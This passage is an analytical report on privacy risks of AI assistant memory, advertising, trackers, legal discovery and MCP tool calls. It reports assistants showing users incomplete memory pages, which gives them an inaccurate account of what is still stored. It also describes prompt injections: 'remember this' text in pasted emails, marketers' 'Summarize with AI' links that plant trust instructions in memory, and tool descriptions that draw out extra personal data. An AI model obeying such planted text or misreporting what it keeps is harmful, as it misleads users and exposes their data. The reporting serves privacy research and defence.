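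Deleting one remark can take several steps. In ChatGPT, the woman with colitis would have to delete both the saved memory and the chat where she wrote the email. If she had connected her Gmail account, the sent email would be a third copy. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users to clear each of these places, and explains that the option "Don't mention this again" does not delete the original source. In Claude, deleting the chat would not delete any memory drawn from it. In Copilot, deleting all memory would not delete the conversation, which Microsoft keeps for 18 months by default.

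### 2,050 memories from real users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT's memories using data from 80 regular users, who obtained it under their GDPR right to their own data and donated it. Of these users, 65 had saved memories, 2,050 in all. In the conversations that produced those memories, ChatGPT saved something after about one message in 11.

The researchers searched the users' messages for terms such as "remember", "store" and "note that". They found a request for only 84 entries, so ChatGPT had saved the other 96% without any detected instruction. The true share of unrequested entries may be lower, because a keyword search misses requests phrased in other ways and the paper lists only English terms, although 48 of the 80 participants came from Germany, Italy, France or Spain. But even if the search missed 900 requests, users would have initiated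 less than half of the entries. The finding also seems to conflict with OpenAI's description of saved memories as dependent on strong cues.

Dash and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classify the entries. It labeled 28% of them as containing personal data as defined by the GDPR, and 7% as containing data from the GDPR's specially protected categories, such as health and religion. Of the 65 participants with saved memories, 91% had personal data stored and 35% had health information. OpenAI's policy at the time was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless asked. On a sample of 100 entries, the model's labels matched human labels only 74% of the time, so these percentages are approximate.

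About half the entries described a state of mind, most often a wish or a goal. One recorded that the user "has been feeling lonely at times". An advertising company would have to infer this from browsing records, but ChatGPT had stored it as a sentence. GPT-4o rated 77% of the entries as direct statements or paraphrases of what people had said and only 4% as unsupported. Some of the rest were guesses, as when a participant asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana.

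Nearly three quarters of the participants were men and about two thirds were under 35, so they do not represent ChatGPT's users in general. The study also covers only the older saved notes, not the newer background summaries.

### Testing what agents hide and keep

Jarin and colleagues studied whether users can see and delete what agents hold about them. They invented two people, each with 83 attributes ranging from favourite food to immigration status, and chose unusual details so that an agent could not easily guess them. They opened free accounts for these people with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. In June and July 2026 they ran about 3,800 chat sessions through automated browsers.

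In some sessions the invented user mentioned personal facts while asking for ordinary help. In others the user pasted in a document or email that happened to contain phrases like "remember this". The researchers then deleted the chats, leaving only long-term memory, which they tested by reading the memory page, asking "What do you remember about me?", and asking about each attribute in turn. The table's first two columns cover only the first kind of session. The last column gives the share of answers that still disclosed a correct fact after the researchers had deleted both chats and memories, averaged over both kinds of session.

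| Agent | Attributes on the memory page | Attributes found by specific questions | Answers disclosing a fact after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 71% | 18% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30% | 4% |
| Copilot | 0% | 35% | 10% |
| Claude | 25% | 25% | 2% |
| Replika | 39% | 48% | 15% |

Jarin and colleagues put the gap between the first two columns at around 20%. The average gap is 21 percentage points, or about 18 of the 83 attributes per agent. The memory pages left out about half of what the specific questions recovered.

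The products' documented design explains part of this gap. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's summary can omit details. Gemini's page lists what a user has asked it to save, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, and the invented users in these sessions had not asked it to save anything. Some answers may also have come from chats that the companies had not finished deleting. An outsider cannot tell whether an answer came from a hidden profile or from a chat still being deleted, and in either case the user cannot find and remove the information.

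Microsoft suggests that users check what Copilot has forgotten by asking, "What do you know about me?" In the audit, Copilot returned 15 attributes in response to a similar general question and 29 in response to specific questions. A user who followed Microsoft's advice could easily conclude that Copilot had forgotten something it still stored.

Pasted text raised the share of attributes stored, by any of the three tests, from 40% to 65% for Copilot and from 31% to 47% for Claude. Copilot's new entries included health and financial details, despite Microsoft's assurance about sensitive data. The agents often wrongly treated the words "remember this" in somebody's old email as an instruction to them.

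The researchers waited 48 hours after the full deletion before testing again, and all five agents still disclosed some information. ChatGPT revealed one invented user's ulcerative colitis and another's estrangement from their parents. Two days may have been too short a wait. OpenAI says deletions take time to spread through its systems, and that it may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Repeating the test after a month would show whether the agents still disclosed the information.

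In a separate test, the researchers had Gemini send emails using prompts designed to draw out personal facts. They counted a fact as leaked if it appeared in the delivered email but not in the current conversation. The leakage rate was 31.9%, and 59 of the 83 attributes leaked at least once, including a home address, a mother's maiden name and an account of drinking to the point of blackout. The rate for identifiers such as passport numbers was much lower, at about 10%. The test shows what can leak, and ordinary emails would probably leak less. The researchers could not compare Gemini with the other agents, which did not send emails unaided.

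The audit has other limits. Each invented user disclosed 83 personal facts in about 13 conversations, which is far more concentrated than most people's use, and two such users on free accounts cannot represent millions. The researchers used GPT-4.1, an AI model, to judge the answers, but this is a smaller concern because its judgments matched human ones on 99% of 500 test responses. The products also keep changing. Anthropic appears to have replaced Claude's memory system soon after the tests, while Meta AI and Perplexity dropped long-term memory during the study. The audit may understate what can be extracted, because the researchers used fairly simple prompts and a determined attacker might get more.

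The landlord example involves a different fault, in which the agent uses a memory in the wrong setting. CIMemories, a benchmark by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, measures this fault in models with persistent memory. It applies contextual integrity, so a model does well if it reveals a remembered fact where the fact belongs and withholds it elsewhere. Jarin and colleagues note that this line of work tests custom-built memory under controlled conditions that may lack the guardrails of commercial products. The scores are therefore better evidence of a model's judgment than of what a ChatGPT or Gemini user would experience.

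### Separate memories and partitioned cookies

ChatGPT offers project-only memory, in which the chats in one project can use information only from each other. This resembles partitioned cookies, which a browser keeps in a separate store for each site. If the woman had written to her manager in a work project with this setting, the note about her colitis could not have reached the email to her landlord.

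A browser can partition cookies automatically because the address bar shows which site the user is on. A conversation has no comparable sign of which project it belongs to, and some messages fit more than one, such as an email to a manager about an illness, which belongs to both work and health. Users must therefore create the projects themselves, and few people change a product's default settings. Cookie partitioning also keeps information from the ad company, whereas project-only memory restricts only what the model may use in an answer. The provider still holds the memories from every project, so anyone who can compel it to hand over data can get them all.

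In the memory system Anthropic now calls legacy, each Claude project had its own separate memory. In the current system, Claude can use a project's memory in chats outside the project unless the user turns off a setting.

Software can only separate health information if it recognises it. Claude's filter for sensitive topics has to identify a gluten allergy mentioned in a request for recipes as a medical fact. Anthropic's rule for financial data is more reliable. Once Claude has used someone's linked bank accounts in a chat, it is designed to save nothing from that chat. This rule is closer to a partitioned cookie because it depends on an event that software can detect with certainty, rather than on an interpretation of what the user wrote.

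### Other safeguards

Memories could stay on the user's device. Jarin and colleagues suggest this for the most sensitive ones, with the device releasing only an altered version when a task needs it. The provider would then have no complete store to search or hand over. But the largest models run on the provider's servers, so any memory they use must still leave the device in some form. Combining local memory with a remote model is also inconvenient. When Claude's Cowork agent runs on a user's computer, it does not use memory.

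Models that run on servers can use protected hardware instead. A sealed area of the processor decrypts the memories, runs the model on them and encrypts the results, so the company operating the machine cannot read them. This would reduce others' access to the memories if the hardware is secure and outsiders can verify which program it is running. It would not have stopped Gemini's emails, because the agent could still include a private fact in a message.

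Expiry limits how much can accumulate. Anthropic deletes memory entries that haven't been updated within a retention period, but only if the organisation has set one. OpenAI keeps saved memories until the user deletes them (OpenAI). Its background process updates old entries, for example by changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". This makes answers more accurate, but it also turns a travel plan into a lasting record of where someone was. No single expiry period would suit every fact. Contact-tracing codes could expire after 14 days because older contacts no longer mattered, whereas an allergy may matter for life.

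Showing where each entry came from would help users find what to delete. Ding and colleagues call this provenance, meaning the source of a stored item, when the agent stored it and how software has since changed it. ChatGPT now lists sources under some replies, with links to the chats, files or emails it used, though OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. Provenance could also prevent some unwanted storage. If the software labelled pasted text as such, it could ignore any instruction in it to remember something.

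Users can protect themselves by rewording their messages. Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewrites a message before ChatGPT sees it, turning "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" They report that over 94% of the rewritten messages kept ChatGPT-style notes from attributing the sensitive fact to the user. But the rewritten question still shows an interest in quitting cannabis, and in the PromptPET experiments, a profiler could infer interests from prompts without identifying details. Using temporary chats is simpler because they create no memories, but they are not erased immediately. Anthropic keeps Claude's for 30 days by default (Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*).

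### Persistence and unnoticed collection

Agent memory is more persistent than a cookie. Someone can clear a browser's cookies in one step, but a remark to an agent may survive in a note, a chat, a summary and a connected app. The remark may also outlast the account. Google's *Make the switch* explains how users can move to Gemini by asking another AI app to summarize their preferences and pasting the summary into Gemini. The earlier provider keeps its copy until the user deletes it.

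Whether collection goes unnoticed is less clear. Copilot displays a notice in a new user's first few conversations and periodically after that, so many people probably know that it has a memory. But that doesn't tell them which remarks it has kept, and the memory pages are incomplete. Jarin and colleagues used invented people, so their audit cannot show what real users notice. Claude comes closest to solving the problem for sensitive topics. It stores them only if the user turns this on, and it displays a notice each time it saves one. This protection depends on how well a filter identifies sensitive topics, and the audit probably tested Claude before Anthropic introduced this protection.

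## How advertisers, courts and police come to use AI conversations and memory

Agent memory could be used for purposes beyond the original one because it lasts and users cannot easily inspect it. Since late 2025, OpenAI and Meta have begun choosing advertisements based on what people tell their assistants, a US court has made OpenAI hand over chats, and marketers have tried to plant entries in assistants' memories. Trackers have also received parts of conversations, though nobody has shown that the companies behind the trackers read them.

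### What ChatGPT's advertisements draw on

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for logged-in adults on its Free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. From the start, OpenAI matched ads to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and earlier reactions to ads, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By 11 August it had also launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

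Saved memories can also influence which ads ChatGPT shows, according to the October 2026 version of OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. Users have one switch for personalised ads and another for the use of past chats and memory.

| Plan or setting | What can influence the choice of advertisement |
|---|---|
| Free or Go, both switches on | Current chat, general location and language, reactions to earlier advertisements, past chats and memories |
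| Free or Go, past chats and memory off | The same, without past chats and memories |
| Free or Go, personalisation off | Current chat, general location and language |
| Temporary chat | No advertisements |
| Plus and higher plans, or Free with fewer messages | No advertisements |

Ad personalisation is on by default, according to IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*. Pogorelec (2026), however, reported on 31 August in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that ads were based only on the current topic, rough location and device type, and that OpenAI would ask users to opt in before it used anything more. Both reports can be right if the rules differ between users. For example, OpenAI does not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area (EEA) or Switzerland, so an account there would fit Pogorelec's description. But that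 description is wrong for ChatGPT in general, because OpenAI has listed past chats among its ad signals since the first day of the test.

Some of those chats predate the advertisements. In November 2024, Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* noted that OpenAI had said it was not currently interested in putting advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI had given free users memory two months earlier. Someone who mentioned a new baby that autumn was telling a service without advertising, but little more than a year later the saved memory could help select an advertisement for prams. OpenAI announced the change, so it was not imperceptible in Koops's sense. But OpenAI now uses the information for a purpose other than the one the parent gave it for, and a setting that is on by default lets the company do this without asking.

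OpenAI gives advertisers totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but not users' chats or memories. An advertiser could still learn something about a person who clicks, because advertisers supply hints about the conversations in which their advertisements should appear. A removal firm that asks to appear in chats about moving house can guess that a visitor who clicked its advertisement was discussing a move. Search advertisers can make similar guesses.

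OpenAI also keeps advertisements away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, but the help page includes no promise that a memory about health cannot influence an advertisement beside another chat. The woman with colitis should see no advertisements while she discusses her treatment, but her illness could conceivably affect the one she sees when she asks about restaurants. Researchers could check this by giving invented users different illnesses and comparing the advertisements they receive.

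This case is weak evidence for the prediction that providers dependent on advertising would use memory by default, because OpenAI was already doing so before March 2026. The company collects the data, benefits from its reuse and decides whether to allow that reuse, so users have no independent gatekeeper.

### Meta and the providers without advertisements

Meta went further than OpenAI in one respect, announcing in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking may later see an advertisement for boots in a different app. People could opt out only by not using the assistant. Meta said it would not choose advertisements based on conversations about subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation, and it left out the EU,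 the United Kingdom and South Korea at launch. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising and had profiles of most of these users before the change, so their chats add to records it already uses to sell advertising.

Microsoft has put ads in Copilot since it was called Bing Chat. Privacy International reported that by late 2024 Microsoft was planning an ad format based on the whole session instead of the latest prompt.

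Anthropic presents Claude as free of advertisements and spent $8 million on a Super Bowl campaign saying so. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos that Google had "no plans whatsoever" for advertisements in Gemini. Anthropic depends on subscribers and business customers, so the condition on gain would predict its restraint. Google depends on advertising and has a strong incentive to use Gemini's conversations, so its restraint is evidence against that condition for as long as it lasts. Google's restraint may not last long. OpenAI's change of mind showed that a statement about plans is not a commitment, and Google has carried advertisements in AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search engine, since October 2024.

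### How a chat's title reaches an advertising company

An AI provider that sells no advertising space still buys ads, and it puts tracking scripts on its website, as online shops do, to learn which ads bring in customers. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) records what these scripts read and traces how a conversation reaches them.

1. The provider adds a script from a company such as Google or Meta to its chatbot's pages.
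2. A user signs up, and the script may copy the email address from the form.
3. The user describes a problem. The chatbot answers and gives the conversation a title that summarises it.
4. The website puts this title in the page's title field, where a news site would put a headline.
5. The script reads the title field, as it does on every website, and sends the contents to its maker.

The script that collects page titles showing what people read on a news site can also collect titles showing what they asked a chatbot, without its maker changing anything. Bekos and colleagues describe this capture as inadvertent, and it is a clearer example of an imperceptible change than anything OpenAI or Meta announced.

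In May 2026 the researchers tested 42 chatbots, connecting from the eastern United States and accepting cookies whenever a site asked. Of these, 21 sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent the user's exact words. One health chatbot passed on a prompt about anxiety and trouble sleeping, and some legal chatbots passed on questions about the user's immigration status. Of the 25 general-purpose chatbots, 13 leaked a title or prompt, and eight of those sent both the conversation and the user's email address to the same company. For six of the eight, the researchers saw an identifier that would let the company link the two. Users who refuse cookies might expose less, and one session per configuration is weak evidence for comparing individual products.

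Some leaks come from session replay, which records visits so that a site's owner can watch how people use the page. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots. Three, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent the prompt and readable parts of the answer to Microsoft's replay service, Clarity. Seventeen of the 20 shared some information with a third party.

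Private chat modes helped a great deal. The project page of *Tracking Conversations* reports 178 pairings of a chatbot with a third-party domain in normal chats and 13 in private ones. These figures overstate the drop, because the first covers all 20 chatbots and the second covers only those with a private mode. No private session exposed the conversation or the user's identity, which is firmer evidence that private modes help.

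### The IMDEA study

Researchers at IMDEA Networks, an institute in Madrid, tested whether cookie choices and paid plans make a difference. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Mistral's Le Chat and Meta AI. The team tested all nine as websites and eight as Android apps, in Spain in May 2026. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) describes the method. The team asked health questions while varying whether the user ignored, rejected or accepted cookies, whether the account was guest, free or paid, and whether the user shared the conversation. Pilot runs gave the same results each time, so the team ran each combination once.

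The IMDEA team found that every service it studied contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. Jazlan and colleagues had found three chatbots, including Gemini and Meta AI, that contacted no third parties. Much of the disagreement comes from definitions, because the IMDEA team counted Google's advertising services as a third party even on Google's own Gemini.

More importantly, six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps sent the companies data derived from the conversation itself. Zahn's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* and Cornelißen's *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (2026) list the main items.

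| What left the service | Where the researchers saw it | What it gives the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Address of the conversation | Five websites, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok | On some services, a link that opens the whole chat |
| Title | Grok, Gemini and Le Chat | A summary of the topic |
| Screenshot and latest prompt | Grok, when a user shared a chat | Part of the conversation itself |
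| Text as typed | Perplexity's Android app | The user's exact words |

These items were often sent with a lasting identifier, such as a Meta or TikTok cookie or a hashed email address. A hashed address can still identify a person because Meta, for instance, can hash its own users' addresses and look for a match.

Rejecting cookies gave partial protection. Trackers at four of the nine services kept collecting data after users rejected cookies, according to Cornelißen, and Rijo reports that 80.8% of the third-party services stayed active. The second figure exaggerates the exposure, because an active service does not necessarily receive anything about the conversation. Rejection appeared to work on Claude. Anthropic's website was set up to forward events to eleven advertising and analytics platforms after a user accepted cookies, and the forwarding did not appear after a user rejected them.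 An ad blocker in the browser cannot stop this forwarding because it runs between servers. The researchers inferred the eleven recipients from a configuration file, according to LeakyLM, the site where they published their first results. The forwarded events included the conversation's address, which only the conversation's owner can open unless they share the chat.

In that first round, Claude's customer support tool, Intercom, received the address of a logged-in user's open page about every two minutes, regardless of the user's cookie choices.

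The team found no clear difference between free and paid accounts, and it did not test business plans. A subscription that removes advertisements from ChatGPT therefore does not necessarily remove trackers.

The researchers have no evidence that any tracker read a conversation. They placed test links inside Grok chats, and over the following hours and days the links were opened 70 times, from 70 internet addresses in 14 countries. This proves that a person or program had processed the text, but the researchers cannot tell from the addresses who was responsible. Grok's conversation links were open to anyone by default. The researchers reported this to xAI, which makes Grok, in April. By 10 September, xAI had not replied and the links were still public.

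Other providers acted faster. Perplexity removed Meta's tracker on 3 April 2026, three days after a user filed a class action against Perplexity, Meta and Google. By the time Bekos and colleagues could run a second experiment, ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers the team had recorded. These scripts help a provider measure its marketing but are not its main source of income, so it can give them up when a lawsuit or bad publicity makes them expensive. OpenAI would lose much more by giving up personalised advertisements.

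Browser assistants, which add an AI model to the browser, collect more than conversations. *Big Help or Big Brother?*, a 2025 audit by Yash Vekaria and others, tested nine of them, including Monica, Sider, Merlin and Copilot. According to UC Davis's account of the audit, they often collected sensitive information and shared it with their own servers and with third-party trackers. Several sent the full contents of the page the user had open, and some included what the user had typed into a form. Such an assistant can collect a bank balance or a test result from a page the user never meant to discuss, whereas a chatbot receives only what people give it.

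### The court order to keep deleted chats

Lawyers reached AI conversations through a lawsuit, from which no AI provider stood to profit. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted chats in which ChatGPT might have reproduced their articles. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI had told users that it removed deleted chats within 30 days. The order immediately made that untrue for most consumer accounts, although their users had no part in the case.

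OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep those it had saved under the order. The dispute then moved to a sample of 20 million older chats. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case. In November Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and in January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order.

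Manual do Usuário, a Brazilian technology blog, cites the handover as proof that AI conversations are not private, whatever a chatbot promises. The blog is right about deletion but overstates the exposure, since the court restricted who could see the logs and what they could do with them. Removing names protects people less than those restrictions do, because people describe themselves in their conversations.

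OpenAI tried to protect its users' data from the order and lost. The order did not cover business customers whose contracts said that OpenAI would store nothing, so the only reliable limit was a design choice not to keep the data.

### Warrants and subpoenas

The first known warrant for ChatGPT prompts became public in October 2025. The suspected administrator of a child abuse site had told an undercover investigator from the US Department of Homeland Security that he used ChatGPT. He pasted in two harmless prompts, one of them about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from Star Trek. The government then asked OpenAI to identify who had typed the prompts and to provide the account's other conversations and payment details.

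Police usually ask for a particular person's records, but here they had a prompt and asked OpenAI who had written it. An unusual prompt can single out one account among hundreds of millions, so the text worked as an identifier, much as a push token did for users of TeleGuard. In the end, investigators did not need the prompt to identify the suspect, because he had revealed enough about his life. The case is good evidence that OpenAI can search its records this way, but weak evidence that the method solves crimes.

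OpenAI says it requires a warrant before disclosing the content of conversations. In the second half of 2024 it received 71 government requests for user data, less than a quarter as many as Apple received for push tokens, and provided information from 132 accounts. OpenAI's total predates most of ChatGPT's recent growth, so it is a poor measure of how often police ask now.

Account details are easier to obtain than conversations, because agencies can demand them with administrative subpoenas, which don't need a judge's approval. *A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies*, by Mario Trujillo of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), reports that the immigration service ICE sent nearly 500 of these subpoenas to Meta, Google and Twitter between 2018 and 2020, and that Homeland Security sent 21 to Reddit in the second half of 2025. Some sought the names of people who had criticised the government.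 ICE withdrew several after users went to court or companies objected. AI providers hold the same sort of account records, so similar demands are likely, but these figures cover only social networks and Google and don't show that any AI provider has received one.

Conversations can also end up in court without the provider's involvement. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of fraud, could not withhold from prosecutors the documents he had prepared with Claude for his defence. Agents had found them on his own devices. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Anthropic's terms allowed it to disclose what users type. The same month, a court in Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of a plaintiff who had no lawyer, treating it as her own preparation for trial. The two rulings concern different protections, and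 neither binds other courts.

### Marketers who write to memory

Some companies want to add to an assistant's memory rather than read it. Many assistants accept a link that opens a new chat with a prompt already filled in. Such links are a convenient way to share useful prompts, but website owners have also used them to try to add to assistants' memory.

1. A site displays a button labelled "Summarize with AI".
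2. The button's link leads to an assistant and contains a prompt that the site's owner wrote.
3. The prompt asks for a summary of the page, then tells the assistant to remember the site as a trusted source.
4. If the assistant obeys, it saves the claim among the user's own preferences, and later answers may favour that site.

Microsoft's security researchers reported the practice in February 2026. Over 60 days they found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, along with ready-made software that produced the links. The report shows that companies tried this, but not how often an assistant saved the instruction or how much it changed later answers. Microsoft had added defences to Copilot, and some previously reported behaviour no longer worked.

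A planted memory could be worth more to a marketer than an advertisement. OpenAI labels its advertisements and says they run on separate systems that do not influence ChatGPT's answers. A false preference planted in memory would influence the answers directly and carry no label, so a person asking which accounting software to buy would have no reason to suspect that a vendor had influenced the reply. The five conditions don't cover this case, because "access by others" refers to reading data. For agent memory, that condition should also include writing data. The provider is a better gatekeeper against planted memories than against advertising, because it earns nothing from them and loses its users' trust if they succeed.

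### Moving a memory to another assistant

On 26 March 2026, Google launched a tool for moving another assistant's memories into Gemini. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, notes that Google's demonstration included a finished profile, described in its own text as "a durable synthesis". The old assistant, not the user, had compiled it from remarks scattered over months of chats. Gaertner sees such a log as more a record of what a system inferred people meant than of what they said.

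The tool makes it easier for people to leave a provider they distrust, because they can take their memories with them. But the profile doesn't record the conditions under which the user shared each fact. If someone uses an ad-free assistant for a year and then pastes its profile into a free ChatGPT account with personalisation on, OpenAI, which sells advertising space, could use facts that the person gave to a company that doesn't. Nobody has documented a case of this, and the user would have chosen to move the profile.

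A single readable profile is also easier to demand than a year of chats. Anyone with access to an unlocked phone, such as an employer, a suspicious partner or a border officer, could ask the assistant for the same summary.

### What the law forbids

European law restricts this reuse more than American law does. Under the GDPR's compatibility test, a provider would struggle to argue that choosing advertisements is close to the purpose for which a user let it remember things, particularly when the memories concern health, so it would probably need consent. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) explains that a setting switched on by default does not provide consent, because the EU's highest court held in 2019 that silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count. OpenAI has not introduced its personalised advertisements in the EEA or Switzerland, which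 is consistent with this reading, although its help page gives no reason.

Trackers fall under a separate rule, the ePrivacy Directive, which requires consent before a company stores or reads identifiers on a person's device. According to Cornelißen, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, thinks the directive also applies when a script passes the data on through a server. The IMDEA team reported its findings to regulators in April 2026. In May the Spanish authority, the AEPD, asked to raise the matter at the board's June meeting, but the researchers do not report the outcome. The AEPD had already published guidance on AI agents in February, in which it expects an organisation that deploys an agent to document its data flows and identify every third party involved (Mondaq's *AEPD publishes guidance on agentic artificial intelligence from a data protection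 perspective*).

American state laws mostly let people opt out of particular transfers of their data. OpenAI shares identifiers with marketing partners to promote ChatGPT elsewhere, and it accepts that some state laws class this as targeted advertising, so users can switch it off. California's right to refuse "cross-context" advertising covers profiles built from a person's activity with other businesses. It doesn't cover advertisements inside ChatGPT that are chosen using ChatGPT's memories, because the data never leaves the company the person chose to deal with. A promise never to sell data has the same gap. All five providers in the study that IAPP describes make some version of that promise, and a company can keep it while using every memory for its own advertising.

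The class actions against OpenAI and Perplexity challenge only the trackers, and they remain allegations.

Utah has gone furthest in limiting what companies can use conversations for. Since May 2025 it has barred suppliers of mental health chatbots from selling or sharing what users type, with some exceptions, and from using it to decide which advertisements to show. The law covers only chatbots that offer something like therapy, so a person in Utah who confides the same troubles to a general assistant has to rely on that company's own rules.

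## Tool interfaces: what an agent reveals when it calls outside services

A restaurant's booking service needs some of what an agent sends it, unlike trackers, which receive parts of conversations as a by-product of how chat websites work. But agents often send more than the service needs. What a call reveals depends on the service's input fields and on what the model writes in them.

### How a call works

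In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose current revision is dated 28 July 2026, the agent's software acts as the client and the outside service runs a server. The specification's *Tools* page (2026) describes the exchange between them.

1. The client asks the server which tools it offers. Each entry in the reply has a name, a plain-language description, and a schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts and marks the required ones.
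2. The client gives this list to the model along with the user's request.
3. The model chooses a tool and writes a value for each input. These values are the arguments.
4. The client sends the tool's name and the arguments to the server.
5. The server does the work and returns a result, which the client adds to the text the model reads. The model then answers the user or makes another call.

The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and use them without the user naming one. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call and that clients show the arguments before sending them.

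### Booking a table

Suppose the woman with colitis asks her agent to book a table for four near her home on Friday, to celebrate the end of her treatment. The booking tool requires a name, a time and the number of guests, and it accepts optional notes. The agent might send this:

```
"name": "book_table",
"arguments": {
  "guest_name": "Anna Keller",
  "time": "2026-12-11T19:30",
  "guests": 4,
  "notes": "Celebrating the end of treatment for ulcerative
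            colitis. No raw vegetables. Lives nearby in Altona."
}
```

The kitchen needs to know about the vegetables but not the diagnosis, the occasion or the home area. MCP treats the notes as a single piece of text and has no way to separate these details. The "guests" input is safer because it accepts only a number.

The table compares this call with two older ways of contacting the restaurant.

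| What the restaurant's service learns | Web form | Page request with a cookie | Agent's call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, time and number of guests | Yes | No | Yes |
| Illness or allergy | If the customer types it | No | If the model includes it |
| Reason for the dinner | If the customer types it | No | If the model includes it |
| Home area | Roughly, from the IP address | Roughly, from the IP address | If the model includes it |
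| A number that recognises the browser next time | Usually, from a cookie | Yes | No, unless the service adds one |

If the agent runs on its maker's servers, the restaurant sees a server's IP address instead of the customer's, so the agent's call can reveal less about her device than a visit to the website would. But she may never see the agent's notes, whereas she would have read her own words before submitting the form.

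An agent can also disclose things without writing them. *SPILLage* (2026), a study of agents on shopping websites, counts clicks and navigation as possible oversharing. An agent would reveal a special diet just by filtering restaurants for it.

### Tools that ask for too much

The model reads a tool's description and follows it like other instructions. A booking company could describe the notes field as "dietary needs, the occasion, and anything else that helps us look after the guest". A helpful model would probably comply, and the customer would not see the wording that prompted it. The company could also require a home address. If the model left it out, the server could return an error naming the missing field. The specification recommends that clients pass such errors to the model so it can correct the call and retry.

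A server can request information more openly by replying that it needs further input and sending a form with a question, such as what the user's account name is. The client asks the user and repeats the call with the answer. The user can decline to answer, whereas a model filling in the notes sends the information before the user can refuse.

Custom GPTs, an older system, show how much data tool makers request when they can. They are versions of ChatGPT that outside developers set up for particular jobs. Some contain Actions, which connect them to other services much as MCP tools do. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2024) examined 119,274 custom GPTs and the 4,592 Actions found in them. The researchers used a language model to sort the descriptions of each Action's inputs into 145 types of data, and human checks put its accuracy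 at about 92%.

Nearly half of the Actions asked for at least five types of data, and a fifth asked for ten or more. Among GPTs with Actions, 9.1% had one that collected passwords, access keys or similar credentials, which OpenAI prohibited. Only 5.8% of Actions had a privacy policy that clearly disclosed what they collected. These figures cover what the Actions requested in May 2024, not what users sent. Fewer than 5% of the GPTs had any Actions.

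Healthy Chef, a GPT that suggested recipes, had a recipe Action that received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences. Its developer had also included an advertising Action, which contributed nothing to the recipe but received the user's whole request, including health details.

### How a service links one call to another

MCP has recently returned to the problem that cookies solved for shopping baskets in 1994, which is how a server remembers a client between requests. Earlier versions of MCP let a server issue a session identifier, which the client sent back in a header with later requests, much like a session cookie. The July revision removed both the sessions and the header, according to its list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The motive was to make servers easier to run, since any copy can now answer any request.

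A server that needs to keep track of a shopping basket now gives the model an identifier, called a handle. In the specification's example, one call creates a basket and returns the handle "bsk_a1b2c3", and the model includes it in the call that adds an item. Unlike a cookie, a handle goes back to the server only if the model includes it in a call, where the client can see it. The guidance suggests that the tool's description state when handles expire, for example after 24 hours of inactivity. If an agent saved a handle in its memory and used it again months later, the handle would become a lasting identifier, but MCP itself doesn't cause this.

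Logins weaken this protection. If the booking service requires an account, each call carries proof of authorisation, and the service can link all of a customer's bookings without a session. The revision tells client software to keep separate credentials for each login service and never reuse them elsewhere. This stops unrelated services from receiving the same credential, but one company can still link its own records.

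Each request should also name the client and its version, as a browser's User-Agent header does. Everyone using that version of the app sends the same information, so it doesn't single anyone out. But servers can also ask clients to put selected arguments in headers, where intermediary computers can read them without reading the body of the request. The specification warns developers not to do this with passwords or personal data.

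The July revision also began phasing out a feature named Logging, which only handles status messages that servers send to clients. Server operators can still keep records of every call they receive. Model Context Protocol (2026) quotes a product engineer, Paul D'Ambra, who says the new design makes it "easier for us to add analytics for our customers' MCP servers". Such analytics can help developers repair tools, as crash reports do. But a supplier whose code ran in hundreds of servers could also see calls from hundreds of services, much as X-Mode could collect locations from the apps that used its kit.

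Some operators may expose data by accident. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the code of 10,655 MCP servers and found that 12.4% could leak credentials or personal information through logs, error messages or results. It did not measure how often they did. This is careless handling, more like Windows sending unencrypted crash reports than GM selling drivers' data.

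### What agents send

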